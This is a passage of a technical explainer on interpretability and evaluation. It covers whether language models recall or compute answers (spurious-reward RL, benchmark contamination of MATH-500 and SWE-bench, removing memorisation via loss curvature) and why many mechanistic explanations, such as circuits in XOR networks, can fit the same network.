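In close comparisons, two crude cues explain about three quarters of the variation in the model's preferences. We would not expect this from a model that converts units and makes random errors.

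A linear formula is biased against the conversion explanation, because an accurate converter's answer would switch abruptly as the margin crossed zero. Sasaki and colleagues therefore also tried S-shaped functions. With these, the exact margin did slightly better than the number and unit differences across all questions (0.83 against 0.82), but still far worse on close comparisons (0.09 against 0.73).

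When the questions mixed metric and imperial lengths, however, the two crude cues predicted preferences less well than the exact margin did (0.70 against 0.78) and were useless on close comparisons. A finer version, which also used how much larger the number or unit was, predicted them better than the exact margin on both sets.

The second test used interchange interventions, which replace part of the model's activity on one question with its activity on other questions. The researchers searched for directions in the activations that correspond to each explanation's variables. They might then take the number difference from "300 cm or 2 cm" (2.18) and the unit difference from "5 m or 8 km" (−3). The total is −0.82, so the model should choose the second quantity.

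With matched examples, the model gave the predicted answer after 89% of swaps of the number and unit differences, 81% of swaps of quantities on a common scale, and 78% of swaps of the four original numbers and unit sizes. Guessing would give 50%, and random directions gave roughly the same result.

This result is evidence that the model's intermediate steps are number and unit differences rather than common-scale quantities. The evidence that the model uses these differences as crude cues comes from the prediction test. This result doesn't add to that evidence, because the predicted answer comes from the exact rule. A model that calculated both differences precisely and added them would always be right, without converting to a common scale.

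Sasaki and colleagues say that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model, and that their methods do not rule out exact computation. They also found that a related model that reasons in writing often converted the units explicitly, for instance from 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm. A model that relies on crude cues when it must answer immediately may still be able to do the conversion when it can write out the steps.

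## Test scores that could come from stored answers or from reasoning

Researchers studying addition can easily write new sums, but a published test's questions and answers may be in a model's training data. A high score could then come from stored answers, reasoning, or both.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, with a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each maths question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. This raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 29.1 percentage points. When the researchers assigned rewards at random, the score still rose by 21.4 points. Models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing from random rewards.

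Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training probably brought out something the model already had. This may have been answers stored during pretraining, when the model learned to predict huge amounts of text, or an existing ability to reason. Shao and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it does not run. The share of answers in which it did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

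### How random rewards can change a model

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than, say, 20%, the algorithm ignores further pushes in the same direction.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters when pushes in both directions are equally common. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, so the limits have little overall effect. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, and then only upward pushes have an effect. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already confident about.

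This favours neither explanation, since a model could be as confident in a stored answer as in a practised method. Clipping also may not be the cause of the gains. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that the clipping effect is too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

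Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, than without it. Much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it already reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples. Wu and colleagues take the recovery as a sign of recall, but a bad prompt could just as easily lower the score of a model that computes its answers.

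### Completing questions from their opening words

Wu and colleagues checked whether Qwen had seen the test by giving it only the beginning of each question. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, continued with the exact words of the original question, "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

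The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% or 80% of it.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 65.8% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 56.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% |
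| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 2.2% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

A model that reproduces a long and specific ending must have stored it, unless the ending was easy to guess. Both models completed 5% of the new LiveMathBench questions when given 80% of the text, so some endings can be guessed. But guessing cannot account for the 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500.

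The best comparison is between the 2024 and 2025 tests from AIME, an American maths competition. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen completed 17 of the 30 questions from 2024 but only 5 of the 30 from 2025, while Llama completed 4 and 3. Being better at predicting how competition questions end therefore can't fully explain Qwen's lead on the 2024 test. As a control outside maths, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing a set of general-knowledge questions.

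Wu and colleagues also checked the models' answers when given only 60% of each question. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%. Qwen must have recovered the missing text for most of the MATH-500 questions it answered correctly, since it could not reliably answer them without knowing what they asked. It may then have solved them by reasoning. In the 2^24 example, it wrote out a count of the possible values before giving the answer.

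The completions therefore almost prove that Qwen had stored many of the questions. They also make it more likely that Qwen had stored answers, because web pages with competition questions often include solutions. They don't show whether Qwen could have solved the same questions without having seen them.

### Problems that nobody had published

Wu and colleagues next wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems at random. Each problem combines whole numbers up to 100, or fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in a chosen number of steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and validated it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems.

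With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better on average than the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

They reasoned that if strong mathematical ability explained the gains on MATH-500, random rewards should also help on new problems. Random rewards did not help there, and they conclude that this rules out the explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because their own account of clipping gives another reason for the failure. On the ten-step problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, so random rewards had little confidence to strengthen. We would expect the same failure whether the model's confidence on MATH-500 came from recall or from skill.

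Suppose training with random rewards has a 0.95 probability of failing to raise scores on the new arithmetic if it works only by helping the model recall stored answers, and a 0.8 probability if it works by strengthening methods the model is already confident in. The failure then favours recall over the other explanation by only about 1.2 to 1. A fairer test would use new problems that the model already solves with confidence.

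In *Mirage or Method?*, a different group, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), similarly looked for tasks that a model often gets right within several attempts but shows no sign of having encountered in training. One was the "Operation" part of KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles meant to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any of its questions exactly, even when given 80% of the text. Random rewards nevertheless raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised them to 82.4% and 76.0%.

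Some of this gain may come from learning how to present an answer. When the researchers rewarded only the format, Qwen reached 37.2%, so format could account for about 10 of the 26 points. On most tasks the models were bad at, random rewards had no effect or made the models worse.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, because the researchers generated their arithmetic problems themselves. They applied random rewards to an OLMo-2 model saved at different stages of its training. The average gain was 4.3 points at the end of the main stage and 26.8 points shortly after the start of the next stage, which used more carefully chosen and task-focused data. There, four of the eight runs climbed from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, however. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve versions saved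 during this later stage, and at one the average score fell by 11.8 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training contained no questions, so the model could not have been practising stored answers. The instruction must have prompted a way of working that the random rewards then sometimes strengthened. They warn that this way of working may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of writing out answers the model could already produce.

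These results refute the general claim that random rewards help only by bringing back leaked answers. But they do not explain Qwen's gains on MATH-500, where leaked questions were available. *Checking the Checkers* notes that these gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, as we would expect if they depended on recall, although a model may also be less confident on harder questions. It describes the dispute as open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

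### Interventions inside Qwen

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They treated a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training with uninformative rewards and correctly afterwards. This definition is weak because a model that had become better at reasoning would also correctly answer questions it had previously got wrong.

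They copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying blocks of ordinary units restored much more accuracy than copying attention heads, and the effect dropped suddenly at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal.

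To test this, the researchers restored the original weights of the ordinary units in layers 18–20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The same change to layers 21–22 lowered it by 6 points. Accuracy barely changed on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training.

This last comparison is less informative than it looks. The original weights already gave correct answers to those questions, so restoring some of them should do little harm, whatever the mechanism. Restoring them should do more harm on questions that only the trained model got right. (Even the supposedly leaked questions were not all of this kind. The original model answered 78% of them correctly in this experiment, although the researchers had selected them because it had got them wrong.)

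LiveMathBench is a better control, and accuracy there stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers reset. Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated because random rewards changed its scores so much, and resetting layers 18–20 lowered accuracy on the selected questions from 88% to 72%. In Wu and colleagues' completion test, however, Qwen did barely better on MinervaMath than Llama. If Qwen was not trained on MinervaMath, layers 18–20 must carry something other than stored answers. But the completion test could have missed questions that Qwen had learned in different words, so its result does not rule out stored answers.

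Yan and colleagues also selected ten units in each layer, partly according to whether the units' outputs promoted the correct answer, and changed their strength. Strengthening those in layer 18 raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. We would expect this from any units that promote the correct answer, whether the network had recalled it or computed it. However, the same procedure had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, and this favours recall.

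Finally, they trained a probe on layer 19 to recognise leaked questions and weakened the relevant units only when the probe flagged one. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The probe flagged nothing in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the researchers did not intervene there and the scores did not change. This shows that the probe is selective, but not that weakening the units would leave reasoning intact.

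The model still answered 60 of the 79 flagged questions correctly. The intervention may have only partly blocked recall, or the model may also have been able to work out those answers. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the numbers in the questions. If layers 18–20 only retrieve stored answers, resetting them should lower accuracy on the original questions but not on the altered ones.

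### Removing the weights used for recitation

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) predicts that if recall and reasoning use separate circuits, disrupting recall should leave reasoning intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran a broad test of this kind on OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a memorised passage, the error rises very sharply in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the others' directions. The average curvature of each of these directions over all the passages is then 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1, has an average of 1. Low average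 curvature is therefore a sign that few passages use a direction.

Merullo and colleagues divided the weights of three late layers into components, ranked them by average curvature and deleted the lowest. They did not have to tell the procedure which texts the model had memorised, although they used memorised texts to choose the layers. The edited model recited only 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

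| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts without a source text | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

This is good evidence that the model does not need the deleted components for most logical reasoning. If it solved such problems by reciting memorised text, we would expect the deletion to cause a much larger loss.

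The drop in maths is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit may have removed memorised sums or a precise mechanism for adding, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Such a mechanism would also occupy directions that most text does not use. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the two was lost.

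The results on facts suggest that the edit removes what a model rarely uses, whether or not the model memorised it. Accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, although a model has to store them. Accuracy on the rarest type, the names of company executives, fell by 78%. So if this edit lowered a model's score on a maths test, we could not conclude that the model had memorised the test.

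They also applied the edit to an image network trained with 10% wrong labels, where memorisation is much easier to identify. Before the edit, the network gave the wrong label to 81.6% of the mislabelled training images and the true label to 10.5%. After the edit, these figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. The network could evidently already classify many of these images correctly, but its stored labels determined the output.

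### Recalling the solution to a coding problem

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

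One reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each problem, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

These examples differ in what they prove. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number and returned details of the description and the repair, including a new pattern for checking usernames. Nobody could work out these details from a number, so the model must have seen them. GPT-5.2 received most of a one-sentence description, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the correct repair, a check for a missing username or password. This is weaker evidence because a good programmer might have written much the same code. Claude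 Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the lines that the repair deleted. This proves it had seen the project's old code, but models receive that code during the test anyway.

A model that recalls a repair perfectly might still have been able to write it without recall, as with the memorised identifier in the earlier worked example. But a correct answer that the model recalled is not evidence of ability, so the problem should count neither for nor against the model.

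The second reason for abandoning the benchmark makes exposure more useful. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

Another problem required a new setting called `edit_only`. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Passing a problem like this is strong evidence of exposure, because ability alone would rarely produce the right name. It can also be evidence of ability, since a model that remembers only the name still has to write code that works. Failing is only weak evidence of low ability, because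 a capable model would rarely guess the name.

### Comparisons that bear on ability

Researchers can learn more by comparing a model's score on programming problems it may have seen with its score on similar problems it cannot have seen. Suppose two models both solve 80% of the old problems, but on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the first solves 70% and the second 20%. Both may reproduce old solutions equally well, but the first is much better at programming. A model's score on the new problems estimates its ability, and the difference between its two scores estimates how much exposure helped.

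Matching the problems is difficult. LiveMathBench is newer than MATH-500 but may also be harder, so a lower score there need not reflect a lack of stored answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified after finding fewer and milder signs of exposure. It later reported that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise alone does not show how much came from better programming and how much from exposure. SWE-bench Pro also has problems from private projects, which models are less likely to have seen. Comparing scores on the public and private problems would help separate the two explanations if the two sets are equally hard.

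Contamination tests cannot replace this comparison, because they can miss contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that further reinforcement learning can hide contamination from methods that would otherwise detect it.

The other approach is to alter the problems. *Learned or Memorized?* tested eight code models this way on 19 sets of problems. The researchers made small changes that a person would ignore, increased them step by step, and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. They expected a model that had memorised a problem to fail abruptly and one that had learned a general method to decline gradually.

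StarCoder had some of the highest sensitivity scores, up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming exercises. Its developers had included APPS in its training data, so the measure seems to detect at least some memorisation. But two test sets that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data had low scores. Defects4J, a collection of software bugs, scored 0.2–0.4, compared with 0.5–0.8 for other bug-repair tests, and CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, scored below 0.1. The study suggests that models may be generalising on these problems.

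Low sensitivity can have other explanations too. If a model does badly on the original problem, its score can't fall much further on altered versions. A model that retrieves the closest stored match could also match a slightly altered problem to the original and give the stored answer, which would still be right. High sensitivity is also ambiguous, as the study acknowledges, because a model may fail on altered problems because it lacks knowledge of the subject.

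Changing a problem so that its answer also changes avoids the trouble with close matches. Suppose researchers replace 2^24 with 2^36 in the question about perfect powers. The correct answer changes from 7 to 8, so a model that answers 7 has probably recalled the original, and one that answers 8 has probably worked it out. Replacing 2^24 with 2^30 would not separate recall from computation, because 24 and 30 both have seven divisors greater than 1 and the answer is still 7. A model that correctly answers many variants with different answers can solve this kind of problem, even if it also remembers the published answer.

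## A tiny network with thousands of valid explanations

Researchers who study large models can compare only the explanations they have thought of, but in a very small network they can list every explanation of a given kind and count how many pass the accepted tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this with networks that compute simple logical functions. In one network, more than 45,000 explanations passed.

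They wanted to know whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, a term they borrow from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the accepted tests.

The network with the 45,000 explanations has two inputs, two layers of three units, one output and 18 connections. The researchers trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, then outputs 1 if both checks succeed.

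### Two ways to search for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues tested both usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then locating it. For the first, they could try every circuit in the XOR network, because there are only 2^18 (262,144) ways to keep or remove its 18 connections. They ran each circuit on its own and called it perfect if it still computed XOR. They then looked for ways to give each unit in a perfect circuit a logical meaning, such as "at least one input is 1". Each meaning had to fit the unit's activity on every input and follow from the meanings of the units feeding it.

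In the second strategy, researchers look for units that carry an algorithm's intermediate values. They test a proposed match between units and values with interchange interventions, the method Sasaki and colleagues used on comparisons of quantities. They run the network on a source input and copy the chosen units' activity into a run on a base input. They then copy the corresponding value from the algorithm's source run into its base run and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

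Suppose the algorithm calculates P ("at least one input is 1") and Q ("the inputs are not both 1"), and outputs 1 if both are true. For the source (0, 0), only Q is true, and for the base (1, 1), only P is true, so both runs normally output 0. But if we copy Q from the source run into the base run, P and Q are both true and the algorithm outputs 1. If a unit in the network carries Q, copying its activity in the same way should make the network output 1 as well.

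Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

accuracy = (pairs with the same output) / (all pairs).

XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs. A placement is perfect if all 16 agree for each intermediate value.

With the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. With the second, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each.

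### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers repeated the search on many other networks. As they increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where they found none. They also searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the full number of interpretations would be higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

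Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Adding functions beyond that made no clear difference. The researchers had expected a reduction because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each one.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 units, three layers of three units and one output. They could not search all of it, so they searched the part from the first three-unit layer to the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. We can join any of these to the unaltered first part of the network to get a circuit for the whole network. So a task with more than four possible inputs can also have many valid circuits. But the part they searched has just 21 connections, so this is weak evidence about how many alternatives a large circuit would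 have.

### Do these explanations exclude each other?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they use the same strategy but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This standard is looser than contradiction, and many of the explanations they count as incompatible can be true together.

The 85 circuits are easy to reconcile because each one computes XOR when we remove the rest of the network. This includes the trivial circuit, which is the whole network. The network contains all 85, and they overlap heavily because it has only 18 connections. Two of them conflict only if someone claims that one is the sole or main cause of the output.

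The interpretations are often compatible too. The researchers list 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. Its first unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. If we count activity above 0.321 as "true", the unit means "neither input is 1". If we count activity above −0.003 as "true", it means "the inputs are not both 1". Both labels are correct because the unit's three levels of activity carry both pieces of information.

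The labels would conflict if they were claims about which distinction the later layers use. Researchers could test this by copying the unit's activity from the input (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0). Under the first label, this switches the value from "true" to "false", so the output may change. Under the second, both activity levels mean "true", so the output should not change. The test would provide new evidence because the circuit-first strategy checks labels only on normal runs.

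Some of the algorithms are logically equivalent. The second network had perfect placements for four algorithms. One outputs 1 if "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1". Another outputs 1 unless "both inputs are 1" or "neither input is 1". Méloux and colleagues placed these two on the same units, with "true" and "false" swapped. They intended to leave out such variants, but some remained. Merging them reduces the four algorithms to two and the twelve placements to six.

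The remaining placements still differ. For example, "at least one input is 1" fits either the first or the third unit of the first hidden layer. The claim that the first unit carries this value implies nothing about the third unit. If *only* the first unit carried it, changing the third unit in the same way would have no effect. But the third unit also had a perfect score, so changing it does alter the output as the algorithm predicts. Both units therefore carry the value, and the claim that only one does is false for either unit.

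The count of 45,500 therefore greatly overstates how much the explanations disagree. Researchers who find one circuit and report it as the mechanism still have a serious problem, because they could have reported a different one if they had searched in a different order.

### Evidence that every candidate predicts

Every circuit interpretation predicts that the network will compute XOR correctly. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, so no number of correct answers can change their relative probabilities.

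The tests do give us reason to prefer explanations that pass to those that fail. In the second network, the researchers tried 56 logical formulas for XOR, and only four had a perfect placement. If the network carried the intermediate values of one of the other 52 in separate groups of units, as the method assumes, the search should have found them. Its failure to do so is strong evidence against those 52 formulas, but it doesn't help us choose among the remaining four.

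*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. One is underspecification, where the data are too limited to tell apart explanations that make different predictions on other data. The other is overdetermination, where each of several mechanisms is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example of underspecification. A hypothetical translation model has training data that mention only male doctors and no other men. One unit makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The explanations "the unit detects doctors" and "the unit detects men" fit these data equally well. They make different predictions about a man who isn't a doctor, and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

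A small example from *The Dead Salmons* shows how overdetermination works. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If we remove either unit, the other is enough to produce the right output. The table shows what three explanations predict.

| Input | Intervention | Only A matters | Only B matters | Both matter | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
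| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The normal runs in the first two rows favour none of the explanations. The third row refutes "only B" and the fourth refutes "only A", so only "both" is left.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation researchers allow, for instance by using simpler probes. For overdetermination, it recommends more varied interventions. Restricting explanations is less convincing when researchers can get new data. For example, testing the translation model on male teachers would be better than deciding in advance that units detect professions.

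### Comparisons with randomised networks

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many locations that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

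Interpretability methods can produce similar false findings, so *The Dead Salmons* proposes running the same method on networks with random weights. If the method scores just as well on those, its result on the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a test that takes little compute can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

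In one experiment, the researchers trained probes on BERT, an early transformer language model, to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words alone carry much of this information, and random layers can preserve it. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did clearly better than probes on the random copies.

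Beating chance is evidence that the information is present rather than absent, while beating random networks is evidence that training added something, rather than that the information was already in the words. Neither comparison would help us choose among the 85 circuits, since all of them perform perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logical function. This is less worrying than the salmon case, because a network that computes a function by luck still has a real mechanism to find.

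### A method flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A network may spread one value over many units. Researchers therefore often convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. They usually allow only linear conversions, such as rotations, but causal abstraction, the general theory behind the method, does not require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens without it.

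They prove that if researchers may use any reversible conversion, every algorithm for a task can get a perfect interchange score on every network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activations in that layer produces that output.
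- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since the input can still be recovered from the layer's activations, the conversion can calculate whatever value the algorithm needs at that point. After the swap, it can choose activations that make the later layers produce the output the algorithm predicts. The conversion then carries out the algorithm itself, much as a flexible probe on the digit adder could do the addition it was supposed to detect.

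The researchers showed that this also happens in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. With a flexible conversion, the interchange score reached 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. A perfect score from such a conversion is therefore about as probable whether or not the model runs the algorithm, so it does not favour either hypothesis.

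Linear conversions were more informative. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only after training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But Sutter and colleagues point out that linear conversions sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also be learning part of the task. Allowing only linear conversions also assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be wrong for some kinds of information.

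A useful check that does not depend on this assumption is to test a flexible conversion on sentences with names it did not see in training. When the researchers did this, the conversion scored low. If it had found a real mechanism for comparing names, it should have worked on new names too.

### Testing circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can test a published circuit against what its description implies. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces three strict tests. In the *equivalence* test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the *independence* test, the performance of the rest of the network should be unrelated to that of the full model. In the *minimality* test, removing any connection from the circuit should matter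 more than removing a randomly added one.

They tested two circuits that other researchers had built into networks by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Predicting a variable name in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
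| Choosing the right name, as with "Juana" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The independence test most directly tests whether a circuit is the only part of the network that does the task. If it is, the rest of the network should have no information about the task. Three of the four discovered circuits failed, which is evidence against their being the only parts that do the task, but not against their doing it. A pass is weaker evidence because it means only that the researchers did not detect a relationship, and they did not study how often the test misses one.

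The failures on minimality show that smaller circuits would do as well. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the right-name circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit reproduced the model.

However, the right-name and later-year circuits reproduced the model significantly better than random circuits, even ones with 90% as many connections as the whole model. The evidence strongly favours each circuit over a random one, but not over a trimmed version of itself.

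### Replies that supply new evidence

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal criteria. Under current methods, an explanation can pass without accounting for the parts of the network it leaves out. A stricter standard would require researchers to show that those parts make no difference. This provides new evidence because it tests further predictions of each explanation, which may be false. The stricter standard can also eliminate every candidate. In the example with A and B, neither single-unit explanation would pass, and researchers would have to consider "both".

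More varied interventions also supply new evidence. If one explanation predicts every result perfectly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that do so. But the right interventions are hard to choose. We knew which ones would separate A from B because we knew how the network worked. In a large model, a backup mechanism may become active only on certain inputs, and researchers may not know which inputs to test.

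*The Dead Salmons* also criticizes interchange accuracy for scoring one hypothesis at a time. Researchers usually test each explanation only with interventions on the units it names. A better comparison would also test each explanation on the interventions designed for its rivals. Researchers would then have to state what each explanation predicts about units it does not name, which would also show whether the explanations conflict at all.

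### Simplicity and other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend judging explanations by a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. Some of these concern evidence. Accuracy is the explanation's likelihood, and fruitfulness is its likelihood on data that researchers did not have when they developed it. Others, such as simplicity, do not depend on the data, so preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well is a prior preference, not new evidence.

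This preference may still be reasonable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such virtues are signs of truth, and if simple explanations have usually turned out to be right in similar networks, that record can justify a prior in their favour. But they also note that simplicity can be measured in several ways, which can rank explanations differently. Researchers might count the entities in an explanation, or measure the length of its description or of the shortest program that generates it. The result can also depend on what counts as a basic step. Computing XOR takes one step if "check whether the inputs differ" is a basic step, but our algorithm with P and Q takes four if the only basic steps are "and", "or" and "not".

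In the XOR networks, preferring circuits with fewer parts did not leave a single explanation. In the example with A and B, it would have been misleading, because the two smallest circuits, A alone and B alone, are tied, and the explanation that remained after the interventions is larger than either.

### Living without a unique explanation

In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to report every explanation that their evidence does not rule out. Before the interventions on A and B, researchers should have reported "A alone, B alone or both". Listing all the explanations adds no evidence and does not favour any of them, but it prevents researchers from presenting an arbitrary choice as a discovery. For example, a patching experiment may show that changing certain components is enough to change the output, but it does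 not show that those components are necessary, or that no others would have the same effect.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how readers understand words such as "encodes", but it suggests that the problem is common. Researchers cannot list every explanation that fits the evidence for a large model, but they can name the alternatives they tested and the ones they did not.

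Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. This view changes the goal instead of adding evidence or a preference. It works well for predicting the XOR network's answers, since every circuit interpretation predicts them correctly on all four inputs.

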